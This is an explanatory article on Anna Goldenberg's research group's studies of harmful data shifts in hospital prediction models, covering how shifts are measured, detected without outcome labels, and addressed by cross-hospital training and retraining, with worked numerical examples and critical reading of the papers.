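# Anna Goldenberg's work on detecting and fixing harmful data shifts in clinical AI

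## What is a harmful data shift, and why did Goldenberg's group study it?

Hospitals use machine learning models to estimate, from a patient's record, the risk of events such as death on the ward or the onset of sepsis. Developers fit these models to data from past patients. If later patients differ from the earlier ones, or the hospital changes how it measures and records them, the predictions can get worse without any error message. Anna Goldenberg, a machine learning researcher in Toronto, has worked with several groups of co-authors on why this happens, how a hospital can notice it and when retraining the model helps.

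Goldenberg is a professor of computer science and of laboratory medicine and pathobiology at the University of Toronto. The Goldenberg Lab's *What We Do* page also lists a chair in biomedical informatics and AI at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) and another at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. The lab builds and deploys health care models, with an emphasis on time series and early-warning systems.

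### Definitions and measures

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven Toronto hospitals co-authored by Goldenberg, defines a data shift as a change in the joint distribution of the data between training and use. The joint distribution is how often each combination of measurements and label occurs. A label is the recorded outcome that a model should predict, such as death within two weeks. Data drift is a data shift that builds up gradually. A data shift is harmful if it makes the model's predictions worse, for all patients or for a subgroup.

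Definitions of dataset shift vary. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) use the term only when a model underperforms, which makes harm part of the definition. It is more useful to separate shift from harm, because many shifts do no damage.

Saying that a model performs worse requires a measure of performance, and three measures recur in this literature. Suppose a model scores ten patients, and the two who later die score 0.75 and 0.55. Of the eight survivors, one scores 0.60, one scores 0.40, and the other six score 0.25 or less.

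The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores above a random patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect model reaches 1. In this example, two deaths and eight survivors make 16 pairs, and the model ranks 15 of them correctly, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags as having it. It depends on the cut-off the hospital sets. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags 12.5% of survivors.

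The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who really have the outcome, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. When the patients are ranked from highest score to lowest, precision is 1/1 at the first death and 2/3 at the second. Averaging the two, a standard way to compute the area, gives 0.83. The chance level for AUPRC equals the share of patients with the outcome, here 0.2, so an AUPRC well above chance in one ward can be no better than chance in a ward where the outcome is more common.

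A shift can change some of these measures and not others. If a new laboratory machine pushed all ten scores up by 0.2, the ranking would not change, so neither would the AUROC or AUPRC. But the survivor who had scored 0.40 would now score 0.60 and set off the alarm, doubling the false positive rate to 25%.

### What can change, and when it matters

The joint distribution P(X, Y) of a patient's measurements X and the label Y equals P(X) × P(Y | X), and also P(Y) × P(X | Y). Researchers usually classify shifts by which of these factors changed.

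In a covariate shift, the mix of patients or measurements, P(X), changes, but the risk for a given set of measurements, P(Y | X), stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an urban hospital that buys rural primary care practices and so starts to admit a different population. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that anyone can identify without labels.

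In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, while patients with the outcome look the same as before. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses the flu season as an example. Goldenberg is the paper's senior author, and it mainly concerns models retrained on data they have influenced. To illustrate the shift with made-up numbers, suppose 80% of patients with flu cough, and 20% of patients without it do. When 5% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or 17%. When 30% have flu, that probability is 63%. A model fitted in summer would therefore badly underestimate the risk in winter. Its AUROC would not change, because the distribution of scores would stay the same among patients with flu and among those without it, so a hospital that watched only the AUROC would miss the problem.

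The relation between measurements and outcome, P(Y | X), can also change, which researchers often call concept shift. Finlayson and colleagues describe a case at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a common sepsis alarm from the software company Epic Systems. After COVID-19 arrived, fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis in the way it had before. The model raised spurious alerts, and the hospital's AI committee switched it off in April 2020.

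Troponin is a blood marker of heart damage, and hospitals have been replacing the older test for it with a more sensitive one. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that the older versions were positive almost only after heart attacks, while the newer ones can be positive in many settings. The upgrade therefore changes both how often positives occur and what a positive means. Subasri and colleagues detected no data shift when two of the seven Toronto hospitals made the switch in February 2015, even though the change looks like an obvious hazard for any model that uses the test.

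Even a shift that does show up clearly may be harmless, and for covariate shift the arithmetic explains why. Let e(x) be the chance that the model is wrong about a patient with measurements x. The overall error rate is the sum of p(x)e(x) over all x, so a move from an old patient mix to a new one changes the error rate by

Σ [p_new(x) − p_old(x)] e(x).

A data shift changes a model's average error rate only if it changes the share of patients on whom the model is likely to err. Suppose a model errs on 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients. On a ward split evenly between the two groups, its error rate is 12.5%. A shift to 70% younger patients lowers the rate to 9.5%, while an equally large shift toward older patients raises it to 15.5%.

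Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, report a case of this kind in data on the readmission of diabetes patients. Accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher on the shifted data than on the original data, yet six of the fifteen existing detectors they compared raised an alarm on every batch. Such alarms waste staff time and, after enough repetitions, staff stop paying attention to them. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) sensibly concludes that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, which matters more than distinguishing covariate shifts from label shifts.

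### The 2008 change of record system

Goldenberg's group had a clear early example of a very harmful shift in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), which Goldenberg co-authored. The paper uses data from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston covering 2001 to 2012. Researchers had used the database heavily, but almost always without the true dates, because the public version protects privacy by moving each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200. Earlier studies had therefore mixed all the years together and split the records at random into training and test sets, which is not how a hospital uses a model. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true year of each stay under a special agreement, so they could train on earlier years and test on later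 ones.

They used 21,877 first intensive care stays that each lasted at least 36 hours. Their models predicted, from the first 24 hours of data, whether the patient would die in the unit and whether the stay would exceed three days. The inputs were seven demographic features and 181 laboratory results and vital signs.

In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which used different item codes. Heart rate, for instance, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model reading raw items lost every measurement it had learned to use and received unfamiliar ones instead, even though there was no reason for the patients themselves to have changed overnight.

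Nestor and colleagues then grouped the 181 raw items by hand into 68 clinical concepts, which took clinical knowledge but no new algorithm. Both heart rate codes became one "heart rate" input, for example, and three glucose tests became one "glucose" input. The table gives their results for predicting death, with models retrained every year on all earlier years. The largest drop is the fall in performance from the first test year to the worst later one. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for time series, and a random forest averages many decision trees.

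| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, clinical concepts | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A loss of 0.29 takes a good model most of the way to random guessing. When predicting length of stay, the random forest lost 0.10 with raw items and 0.03 with clinical concepts. Yearly retraining did not quickly fix the models that used raw items, because years of old-format records far outnumbered the new ones. Only the GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Two automatic ways of condensing the items also performed worse than the manual grouping.

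The shuffled test used in earlier work would have hidden much of this. It gave the random forest on raw items an AUROC of 0.82, while the true yearly average was 0.76. With clinical concepts, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85. Random splitting overstates the performance of a fragile model more than that of a robust one.

A year later, Adam and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a successor database from the same hospital, and did not see the same sharp drop in 2008. They attribute this to having mapped the items across the two record systems beforehand. This is not a clean replication, because they used different features and MIMIC-IV gives only approximate years, but it fits the earlier finding that most of the damage came from changes in how data were recorded. The remedy requires someone to know that the system has changed. Nestor and colleagues' groupings also apply only to MIMIC, so another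 hospital would need its own clinicians to draw up new ones.

### A silent trial of a kidney model

Running a model on old records shows how it would have performed. In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients' data, but clinicians do not see its output, so a bad prediction cannot affect anyone's care. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a silent trial whenever a model moves to a new clinical setting. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), again co-authored by Goldenberg, describes one at SickKids that went wrong in an instructive way.

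The model was for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. Some cases resolve on their own, while others need surgery. The model used ultrasound images to estimate which kidneys had an obstruction that would lead to surgery. The original data covered 1,643 kidney observations from 294 patients, and the model reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of that data.

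From August to December 2020, the team ran the model on new patients, giving 523 observations. Sensitivity and the false positive rate were both 100%, meaning that the model flagged every kidney. The AUROC fell to 0.50 and the AUPRC was 0.26, equal to the share of obstructed kidneys in the new data (136 of 523), so the model did no better than chance.

Two data shifts could plausibly have explained the model's poor performance. The new patients were younger, with a mean age of 35 weeks against 61, and the share of obstructed kidneys on the right side had risen from 36% to 42%. But giving the model age and side as extra inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The original images were jpeg files and the new ones were png files, and running both through the same cropping and normalisation did not remove the difference. When the team saved the new images as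 jpegs before feeding them in, the AUROC rose to 0.84 from images alone, and 0.85 with age and side included.

Those two figures come from the same images the team had used to find the fault, so they are somewhat optimistic. A second silent trial was a fairer test and gave AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.91. By then the team had also retrained the model on the first trial's data, which may explain as much of the further gain as the repair does. The false positive rate was still 46% to 48% at the chosen cut-off. The clinicians had set that cut-off for high sensitivity because missing an obstruction is worse than a false alarm.

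The random test split could not have exposed this fault because its images came from the same pool as the training set. Finding it required new patients and their outcomes. Nestor and colleagues had years of completed records, and the SickKids team could collect the surgical decisions before anyone relied on the model, but a hospital already using a model is in a worse position.

If a ward uses a model to score 100 new patients a week for the risk of death within two weeks, the outcomes, or labels, for the first week's patients are complete only at the end of the third week. By then the model has scored 300 people. If about ten of the first 100 patients die, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the ward could not reliably tell whether the model was still at 0.85 or had dropped to 0.75. It would have to wait for more deaths while clinicians kept acting on the scores. The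 wait could be much longer in hydronephrosis, where doctors may follow a child by ultrasound for several years. Subasri and colleagues call it impractical to update models only after their performance has visibly deteriorated, and argue for label-agnostic detection, which detects a data shift without the new patients' outcomes.

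## How can a hospital detect a shift before outcomes are known?

A hospital has a patient's measurements and the model's prediction the same day, but it learns the outcome, or label, later. Label-agnostic detection uses only the measurements and predictions. It compares recent patients with an earlier group and tests whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. Subasri and colleagues built such a detector and tried it on records from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community.

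### The 2025 study

The records come from GEMINI, a Canadian hospital data network. They cover 143,049 adults, with a mean age of 68, who stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours between January 2010 and August 2020. The team used 91 features per patient, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative details, and averaged each one over 24-hour periods for up to six days. An LSTM network used these averages to estimate the probability that the patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. It made its first prediction 24 hours after admission and a new one every day.

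The team simulated deployment on past records, so no hospital used the model on its patients for this study. They developed the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020. Since they did the analysis in 2022, they knew all the outcomes and could check whether a shift had done harm.

The simulation may slightly favor the model because of how the team filled in missing values. They carried the previous value forward or, if there was none, carried a later one back. A live system making a prediction on a patient's first day could not use a blood test from the third. The article does not specify whether the team filled gaps using only data available at the time of each prediction.

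Accuracy differed between diagnostic groups. The AUROC was 0.87 for infectious diseases and 0.86 for circulatory diseases, but 0.77 for tumours and 0.75 for a group of mostly palliative care patients. Adding diagnosis codes as inputs raised overall performance but widened the gaps between groups, which was a reason not to use them.

### How the detector works

The first step is to split the records into source data, which represent the data the model was trained on, and target data, which represent the data it receives in use. A test of a move between hospital types, for example, can use community hospitals as the source and academic hospitals as the target. The team also held back a fifth of the source patients as a control, because a good detector should find no shift between two groups of source patients.

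The second step shrinks each patient's record. With 91 features over six days, a record can hold 546 numbers, and statistical tests lose power when they compare so many at once. The team therefore trained an LSTM on the source data and represented each patient only by the model's output. Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola proposed this technique, the black box shift estimator (BBSE), for label shift in 2018.

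Suppose a share π of patients die, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the distributions of the model's output s among patients who die and patients who survive. The distribution over all patients is π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s). In a label shift, π changes to some new value π′ while f₁ and f₀ stay the same, so the overall distribution changes by

(π′ − π) [f₁(s) − f₀(s)].

As long as the model scores patients who die differently from those who survive, a change in the death rate shows up in its outputs before anyone knows who died. Anything that alters the measurements the model relies on can also change its outputs.

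The third step compares the two sets of outputs using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a function that is 1 when two outputs are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. For m source outputs s₁, …, sₘ and n target outputs t₁, …, tₙ, the usual "biased" estimate, which includes each output's comparison with itself, is

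MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(tᵢ, tⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(sᵢ, tⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first two terms measure how similar the outputs are within each set, and the last how similar they are across the sets.

In a small example, two source patients have outputs of 0.1 and 0.2, two target patients have outputs of 0.6 and 0.7, and a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 0.08), measures the similarity between outputs. The similarity between 0.1 and 0.2 is 0.88, so the average within the source set, including the two self-comparisons, is 0.94. The average within the target set is also 0.94. The four comparisons across the sets average 0.06. MMD² is then 0.94 + 0.94 − 2 × 0.06, or about 1.77 using the unrounded terms, which is close to the maximum of 2.

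A permutation test checks whether a distance is larger than chance would produce. It repeatedly shuffles all the patients, splits them into two new sets of the same sizes and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original. In the example, the other ways of pairing the four patients give an MMD² of only 0.09 or 0.15. But there are only six ways to split four patients into a source pair and a target pair, and two of them reproduce the original pairing, so the p-value cannot go below 1/3 and the test cannot detect even an enormous shift.

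The fourth step repeats the test with more and more target patients to find out how many the detector needs. The fifth step replaces fixed comparisons with monitoring over time. The detector tests the patients in a 14-day window, which moves forward one day at a time. Subasri and colleagues chose 14 days because the average stay was just under two weeks and that length balanced the number of cases against the speed of response.

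The team chose BBSE and MMD after testing several combinations on artificial shifts, which they made by adding random noise to the data or swapping features. The alternatives included principal component analysis, which condenses many features into a few weighted sums, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The right answer is known for artificial shifts, but the combination that detects them best may not be the best for real hospital changes, such as doctors ordering fewer of one blood test.

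### Shifts found and not found

BNP (brain natriuretic peptide) is a blood marker of heart failure, and D-dimer is a blood marker of clotting. The table gives the results for the real data.

| Change | Comparison | Data shift detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Between age groups | Yes, below 65, and larger for younger groups |
| Sex | Between men and women | No |
| Admission source | Patients from nursing homes or acute care institutions | Yes |
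| Hospital type | From community to academic | Yes |
| Hospital type | From academic to community | No |
| Troponin | Upgrade to a more sensitive test at two hospitals | No |
| BNP | Fewer tests at one hospital | Yes |
| D-dimer | Fewer tests at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Before and during the pandemic, in aggregate | No |
| COVID-19 | 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The results for age and sex make sense because the detector compares predicted risks of death, which depend heavily on age and probably much less on sex. A ward could therefore change from mostly men to mostly women without triggering an alarm.

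The result for hospital type is more surprising, because MMD gives the same distance whichever set comes first. The most likely explanation is that each direction uses a different LSTM. A model trained on patients from community hospitals may give unusual outputs for patients from academic hospitals, even if the reverse is not true. A detector built on a model's outputs therefore measures how a shift affects those outputs, so another model on the same ward might need its own detector.

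The article gives conflicting dates for the two changes in test volumes. It first places the BNP shift in 2015 and the D-dimer shift in 2018. It later places the fall in D-dimer tests in a monitoring period from March 2015 to July 2016, and the fall in BNP tests in one from September 2017 to January 2019. One of the two passages must have the tests reversed.

Averaging over a long period probably hid a short disturbance from COVID-19. If only a share ε of the target patients come from a changed distribution, the MMD is ε times what it would be if they all did, and MMD² is ε² times. A change confined to one month in six would therefore reduce MMD² to 1/36 of its full value. The first wave and Ontario's first lockdown fell in April 2020, and a 14-day window could isolate them.

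Window length may also affect the date of an alarm. Two earlier analyses of GEMINI data used the same pairing of BBSE and MMD. Krishnan, Subasri and colleagues (2022), in *CyclOps*, detected a shift in March 2020 using a 30-day window. In a conference abstract also titled *CyclOps*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) used a 60-day window and detected it from April onwards. The analyses may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

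### Blind spots and false alarms

BBSE cannot detect a change in the relation between measurements and outcome if the model's outputs stay the same. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate among patients to whom the model assigns a risk of 0.4. If the mix of patients and their measurements stays the same, the outputs do not change and the MMD stays near zero, but the true risk is now 0.2. This is a concept shift, and no method that uses only measurements and predictions can detect it, because those data are statistically identical before and after the new treatment.

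The troponin result would be harmless if the model relied so little on troponin that the upgrade hardly mattered. But the upgrade may have changed what a given troponin value meant for the patient without changing the overall distribution of the model's outputs, which would be worrying. A hospital could test the troponin values directly to see whether the inputs had changed, but it would need labels to tell whether the predictions had become worse.

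The detector can also raise an alarm over a harmless shift. In the 2022 abstract, it signalled a shift during the first wave while the model's AUPRC rose. The model may not have improved, since the chance level of AUPRC rises with the death rate, but the increase does not suggest that the model was failing. In the 2025 study, the detected shifts did coincide with lower AUROC, AUPRC or both, but the team needed the labels to establish this.

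Repeated testing also causes false alarms. Sliding a 14-day window from 1 March 2019 to 31 August 2020 gives 537 windows. The team settled on a threshold of .01 for triggering retraining, which means about five windows would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. At the more common threshold of .05, about 27 would. Neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days, so false alarms would tend to come in runs, and a week of consecutive alarms is much weaker evidence than it looks. The April 2020 alarm is credible mainly because there was an obvious outside cause at the time. The article describes no correction for repeated testing, and a hospital would need one to run this detector for years.

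A stricter threshold requires more patients to detect the same shift. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how many patients detection can require. Ali Kore, Vallijah Subasri and Elham Dolatabadi worked on both that paper and the 2025 study. The 2024 experiments used 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, which runs the 2025 study's two community hospitals, and a model that looked for 14 findings such as pneumonia. The researchers then added patients of one kind to the target set and recorded when the detector picked up the shift.

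With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when extra men made up half the target set. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once extra men made up 40% of the set. Sensitivity also varied a lot between groups. With 4,000 images, adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% more patients aged 65 or over. The team could not explain the difference and warned that detectors might protect some groups better than others.

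These figures come from images and do not transfer directly to ward records, but sample size matters there too. The 2025 study averaged about 510 patients every 14 days across all seven hospitals, or 73 per hospital, though readmissions would make the number of stays higher. A single hospital checking only its own data in 14-day windows would probably detect only large shifts. A longer window includes more patients but delays the alarm.

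Kore and colleagues also tested whether they could detect the arrival of COVID-19. Their detector, which combined the model's outputs with a compressed version of the images, picked up the first wave after a delay, while the model's AUROC barely changed. They see this as an argument for shift detection, because performance monitoring had missed a plain change in the patients. It is equally an example of an alarm without a measurable loss of accuracy. Their most practical suggestion is to treat an alarm as a reason to collect labels and test the model again, so that a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking. Retraining the model automatically after every alarm would be riskier.

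### Detecting a loss of accuracy

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should test for a shift and for a loss of performance separately. The null hypothesis of the first test is that the old and new data have the same distribution. The second test's is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which the user sets in advance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.82 would not count as a loss of performance, however large the sample. The second test normally needs labels, so they propose running it only after the first has found a change, and then looking for the subgroups affected. For hospitals that monitor many features and subgroups at once, they recommend procedures that limit the proportion of alarms that are false as the tests accumulate.

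Other researchers have tried to detect a loss of performance without labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that uses disagreement between models as a warning sign. Several models that fit the old data about equally well should mostly agree on familiar patients. If they disagree much more on new patients, the old data are not enough to determine the right predictions for those patients, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong.

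D3M gets its alternative models with little computation by giving the neural network a final layer that holds a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of fixed values. On a batch of m held-out patients, it draws K alternative sets of predictions, calculates how often each set differs from the main model's predictions, and keeps the largest of these disagreement rates. If three sets differ from the main model on 4, 7 and 5 patients out of 100, the batch's value is 0.07. D3M repeats this over many batches to find which values are normal for the old data. In use, it calculates the same value for each batch of new patients and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the normal values. The hospital does not have to keep the training data at hand, which helps with privacy.

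The paper includes a test close to the Toronto problem, predicting death within 14 days for general internal medicine patients. It does not name the dataset. Amol Verma and Fahad Razak, who co-authored both this paper and the 2025 study, work with GEMINI data, so it may be GEMINI, but this is a guess. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in the half-years that followed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other detectors. When the team trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more and more older patients to the test data, accuracy fell clearly, and all the methods detected the shift. D3M's advantage on these data was therefore that it raised fewer alarms when the shift was harmless.

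On public benchmarks where accuracy was known to fall, D3M usually did better than black box shift detection, which also uses the model's outputs. With batches of ten tissue images from a different hospital, D3M detected the problem 89% of the time and black box shift detection 16%. With batches of 50 heart disease records, the rates were 69% and 46%, but D3M's rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, so a hospital could not rely on getting the average rate.

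Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also prove a limit on the method. If accuracy falls but the new patients do not produce more disagreement than the old ones, D3M's chance of raising an alarm is of the same order as its false alarm rate. Such a failure is less likely when the starting model is more accurate. D3M would still miss the shift in the treatment example above, because the alternative models would receive the same measurements as before and would disagree no more.

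### CyclOps

The detector in the 2025 study is part of CyclOps, an open-source toolkit from the Vector Institute for building and checking health care models. The December 2022 preprint by Krishnan and colleagues describes its three main parts. One extracts records from hospital databases, another cleans them and converts them into model inputs, and the third monitors a model for data shifts.

The monitor has the same structure as the pipeline in the 2025 article. A "shift applicator" splits real records into source and target data or adds artificial changes, a "reductor" condenses each record, and a "tester" compares the two sets. Users can vary the sample size or run a sliding window. The preprint already included examples of BBSE with MMD on GEMINI data. In one example, a decision-tree model from community hospitals had an AUROC of 0.94 on patients from similar hospitals and 0.67 on patients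 from academic ones.

Goldenberg did not co-author the 2022 conference abstract, which has eleven authors, or the preprint, which has twelve. Eight of the preprint's authors later wrote the 2025 article with her and two others, and it describes its pipeline as part of the broader CyclOps framework. These publications show that she co-authored a study that used and extended CyclOps's monitoring approach, but they give no basis for calling her the developer of CyclOps.

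The toolkit has since changed. Its README, *cyclops*, lists modules for data, models, prediction tasks, evaluation, monitoring and reports, and the toolkit offers shift detection through an optional outside library, Alibi Detect. A tool for querying hospital databases, cycquery, is now a separate package on PyPI's *Vector Institute* page. In an undated announcement, the Vector Institute wrote that radiology and patient safety teams at local hospitals were using the model reports to monitor their models. This is evidence of some practical use of the reports, but not specifically of the shift detector.

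Development of *pycyclops* appears to have slowed. In September 2025, the software index ecosyste.ms listed 201 downloads in the previous month and a latest release that was eight months old. The project's website was still online in February 2026. By then hospitals had other tools, and in May 2026 Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) released *dashi*, a Python library that maps how health data change over time and between hospitals. It can also train a model on each period or hospital and test it on all the others, which measures the loss of accuracy directly but requires the labels.

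## Do training across hospitals and retraining restore accuracy?

Detecting a data shift helps only if the hospital can respond to it. Subasri and colleagues tried two remedies. Transfer learning trains a model on data from some hospitals, then fine-tunes it on data from the hospital that will use it. Continual learning repeatedly updates the model with new data while it is in use.

### The damage

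The table shows how much the main shifts reduced accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets. The article gives one pair of figures for respiratory diseases, which covers both changes in testing.

| Data shift | Patients | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community to academic hospitals | 65 or older | −0.05 (0.003) | −0.02 (0.01) |
| Community to academic hospitals | Younger | +0.07 (0.02) | −0.26 (0.02) |
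| Fewer BNP or D-dimer tests | Respiratory diseases | −0.12 (0.03) | −0.26 (0.03) |
| Fewer BNP tests | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 (0.04) | −0.21 (0.11) |
| Fewer D-dimer tests | Digestive diseases | −0.16 (0.02) | −0.21 (0.03) |
| Fewer D-dimer tests | Tumours | −0.11 (0.06) | −0.22 (0.05) |

For younger patients, the AUROC rose while the AUPRC fell sharply. Both can happen if a smaller share of these patients die in academic hospitals. Suppose a cut-off catches half of the deaths and wrongly flags 5% of survivors. If 10% of patients die, deaths make up 53% of flagged patients. If 3% die, they make up only 24%, even though the model separates deaths from survivors equally well. The main text does not give death rates by age and hospital type, so this is only a possible explanation.

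The losses after the changes in testing are larger but less certain. The standard deviations probably describe the spread over five training runs with different random starting weights. If so, they leave out the uncertainty from having few deaths in a subgroup. These losses were also picked from more than a dozen diagnostic groups, and the largest of many noisy estimates tend to be overestimates.

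It is odd that a fall in tests for heart failure would do the most harm among patients with nervous system diseases. Comparing two periods at one hospital also captures everything else that changed between them, and some of the detected shifts coincided with changes in the share of patients who died. The loss for respiratory diseases is more plausible, since doctors use both tests to find out why a patient is short of breath.

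### Training across hospitals

The team built one model for the academic hospitals, one for the community hospitals and one for all seven. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and measured performance at each hospital separately.

With pretraining only, a hospital uses the model unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training on the hospital's own records, for one or ten passes through the data, but updates only the last layer. In a network of this size, that layer has about 129 of the roughly 245,000 adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning can therefore change how much weight the model gives to the patterns it already detects, but it cannot add new ones. This limits how much a small hospital's data can harm the model's accuracy. The team also ran ablations, which leave one hospital out of the training data to see whether the model performs better without it.

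Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at academic hospitals (standard deviation 0.02) and by 0.04 at community hospitals (standard deviation 0.04). The AUPRC rose by 0.06 at both types. Pretraining only on community data raised the AUROC at community hospitals slightly more, by 0.05 (standard deviation 0.03), and raised their AUPRC by the same 0.06.

These gains would be useful if real, but they are small compared with their spread. At community hospitals, the gain from training on all sites is no larger than its standard deviation. The extra 0.01 from community-specific pretraining is too small to show that either method is better. The main text also doesn't give the baseline for the gains, so readers can't subtract them from the losses in the table to work out how much accuracy the training restored.

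More data did not always help. Performance at academic hospitals consistently got worse as the team fine-tuned with more data from community hospitals. Fine-tuning by hospital type improved results everywhere except at hospital 2, which did best when the team left out hospital 3. The share of patients in the mostly palliative diagnostic group differed by 17 percentage points between these two hospitals, the largest gap between any two. This group also had the lowest AUROC.

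Extra data can make an estimate worse if they come from a hospital where the risk is different. For example, suppose a hospital has records of 50 patients of one kind, whose true risk of death is 10%. An estimate of that risk from those records alone has a typical error of about 4 percentage points. A second hospital offers 150 similar records. If the true risk at the second hospital is 12%, the pooled estimate is slightly too high, at 11.5% on average, but the larger sample reduces the typical error to under 3 points. If the true risk there is 30%, the pooled estimate averages 25%, and the typical error grows to about 15 points. Extra data reduce random error but can add a systematic error, which does not shrink however many records the second hospital sends.

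A neural network can avoid some of this error if its inputs identify the kind of patient or hospital. Two patients may have similar blood tests while one is receiving palliative care and the other full treatment. If the model's inputs do not distinguish them, its prediction has to be a compromise between the two. This may have happened with hospitals 2 and 3, but the team did not test this explanation directly. They also compared many options on the same test data, including leaving out hospital 3, so the best result for hospital 2 may be partly due to luck.

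The results also show that the detector is not a reliable way for a hospital to choose its training data. It found no shift from academic to community hospitals, yet community hospitals appeared to do best with a model trained on community data.

### Updating after an alarm

Transfer learning prepares a model for a particular hospital, but conditions there may keep changing. The team simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020 and compared three ways of updating the model. The first updated it at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The second updated it after the detector found a data shift, using the most recent 7 to 270 days of data. The third also updated it after a detected shift, but used all the data collected by then.

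Updating after a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings were:

- an update every 120 days
- training data from the previous 60 days
- a threshold of P < .01 for detecting a shift
- 1,000 encounters in each test for a shift
- all encounters kept for training.

The main text does not explain how updates could happen "every 120 days" and also depend on an alarm. An alarm may have triggered an update only if at least 120 days had passed since the last one, or the system may have decided every 120 days whether to update. Either way, the 18-month simulation would have contained only about four or five updates, so the result depends heavily on when they happened.

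This also complicates the comparison with fixed intervals, none of which was longer than 60 days. The triggered method may have performed better partly because it updated less often. A fairer comparison would include a fixed interval of 120 days.

Updating a model too much can make it less accurate. The team found that longer training led to both catastrophic forgetting and overfitting. In catastrophic forgetting, a neural network trained on new data loses what it learned from older data, because training changes the same weights that stored the earlier patterns. For example, a model updated on patients from a COVID-19 wave could get worse at predicting deaths from heart failure. In overfitting, a model learns accidental details of its training data that do not hold for other patients.

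At the study's average rate, 60 days of data covers about 2,200 patients, a small fraction of the data behind the original model. A longer period would add patients but also more records from before the shift. Even with 60 days, an update made two weeks after a sudden shift would draw about three quarters of its data from before the shift. Retraining also requires labels, unlike detection, and the newest patients' labels would be incomplete.

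How far back training data should go probably depends on the hospital and the task. The EMDOT framework, which Chen and Lipton helped develop in 2023, simulates the training choices available at each point in the past and tests the resulting models on all later periods. Whether models did better with all past data or only a recent window depended on the dataset.

The timing of updates may vary just as much. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing models, describes a study that followed four models for two and a half years. The models stayed effective for more than a year, then gradually declined until they needed retraining. A 120-day schedule would have meant several updates before they needed one.

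The 1,000-encounter setting would be hard for a single hospital to copy. That number covers roughly everyone on the wards of all seven hospitals combined during a 14-day window, including patients already there at the start. An average hospital would need about six months to admit that many.

Subasri and colleagues also tried updating the model only on encounters it had predicted correctly, or only on those it had predicted as positive. Using all encounters worked better. This makes sense, because dropping the model's mistakes removes the cases that could correct it, and keeping only predicted deaths removes most of the survivors needed for comparison.

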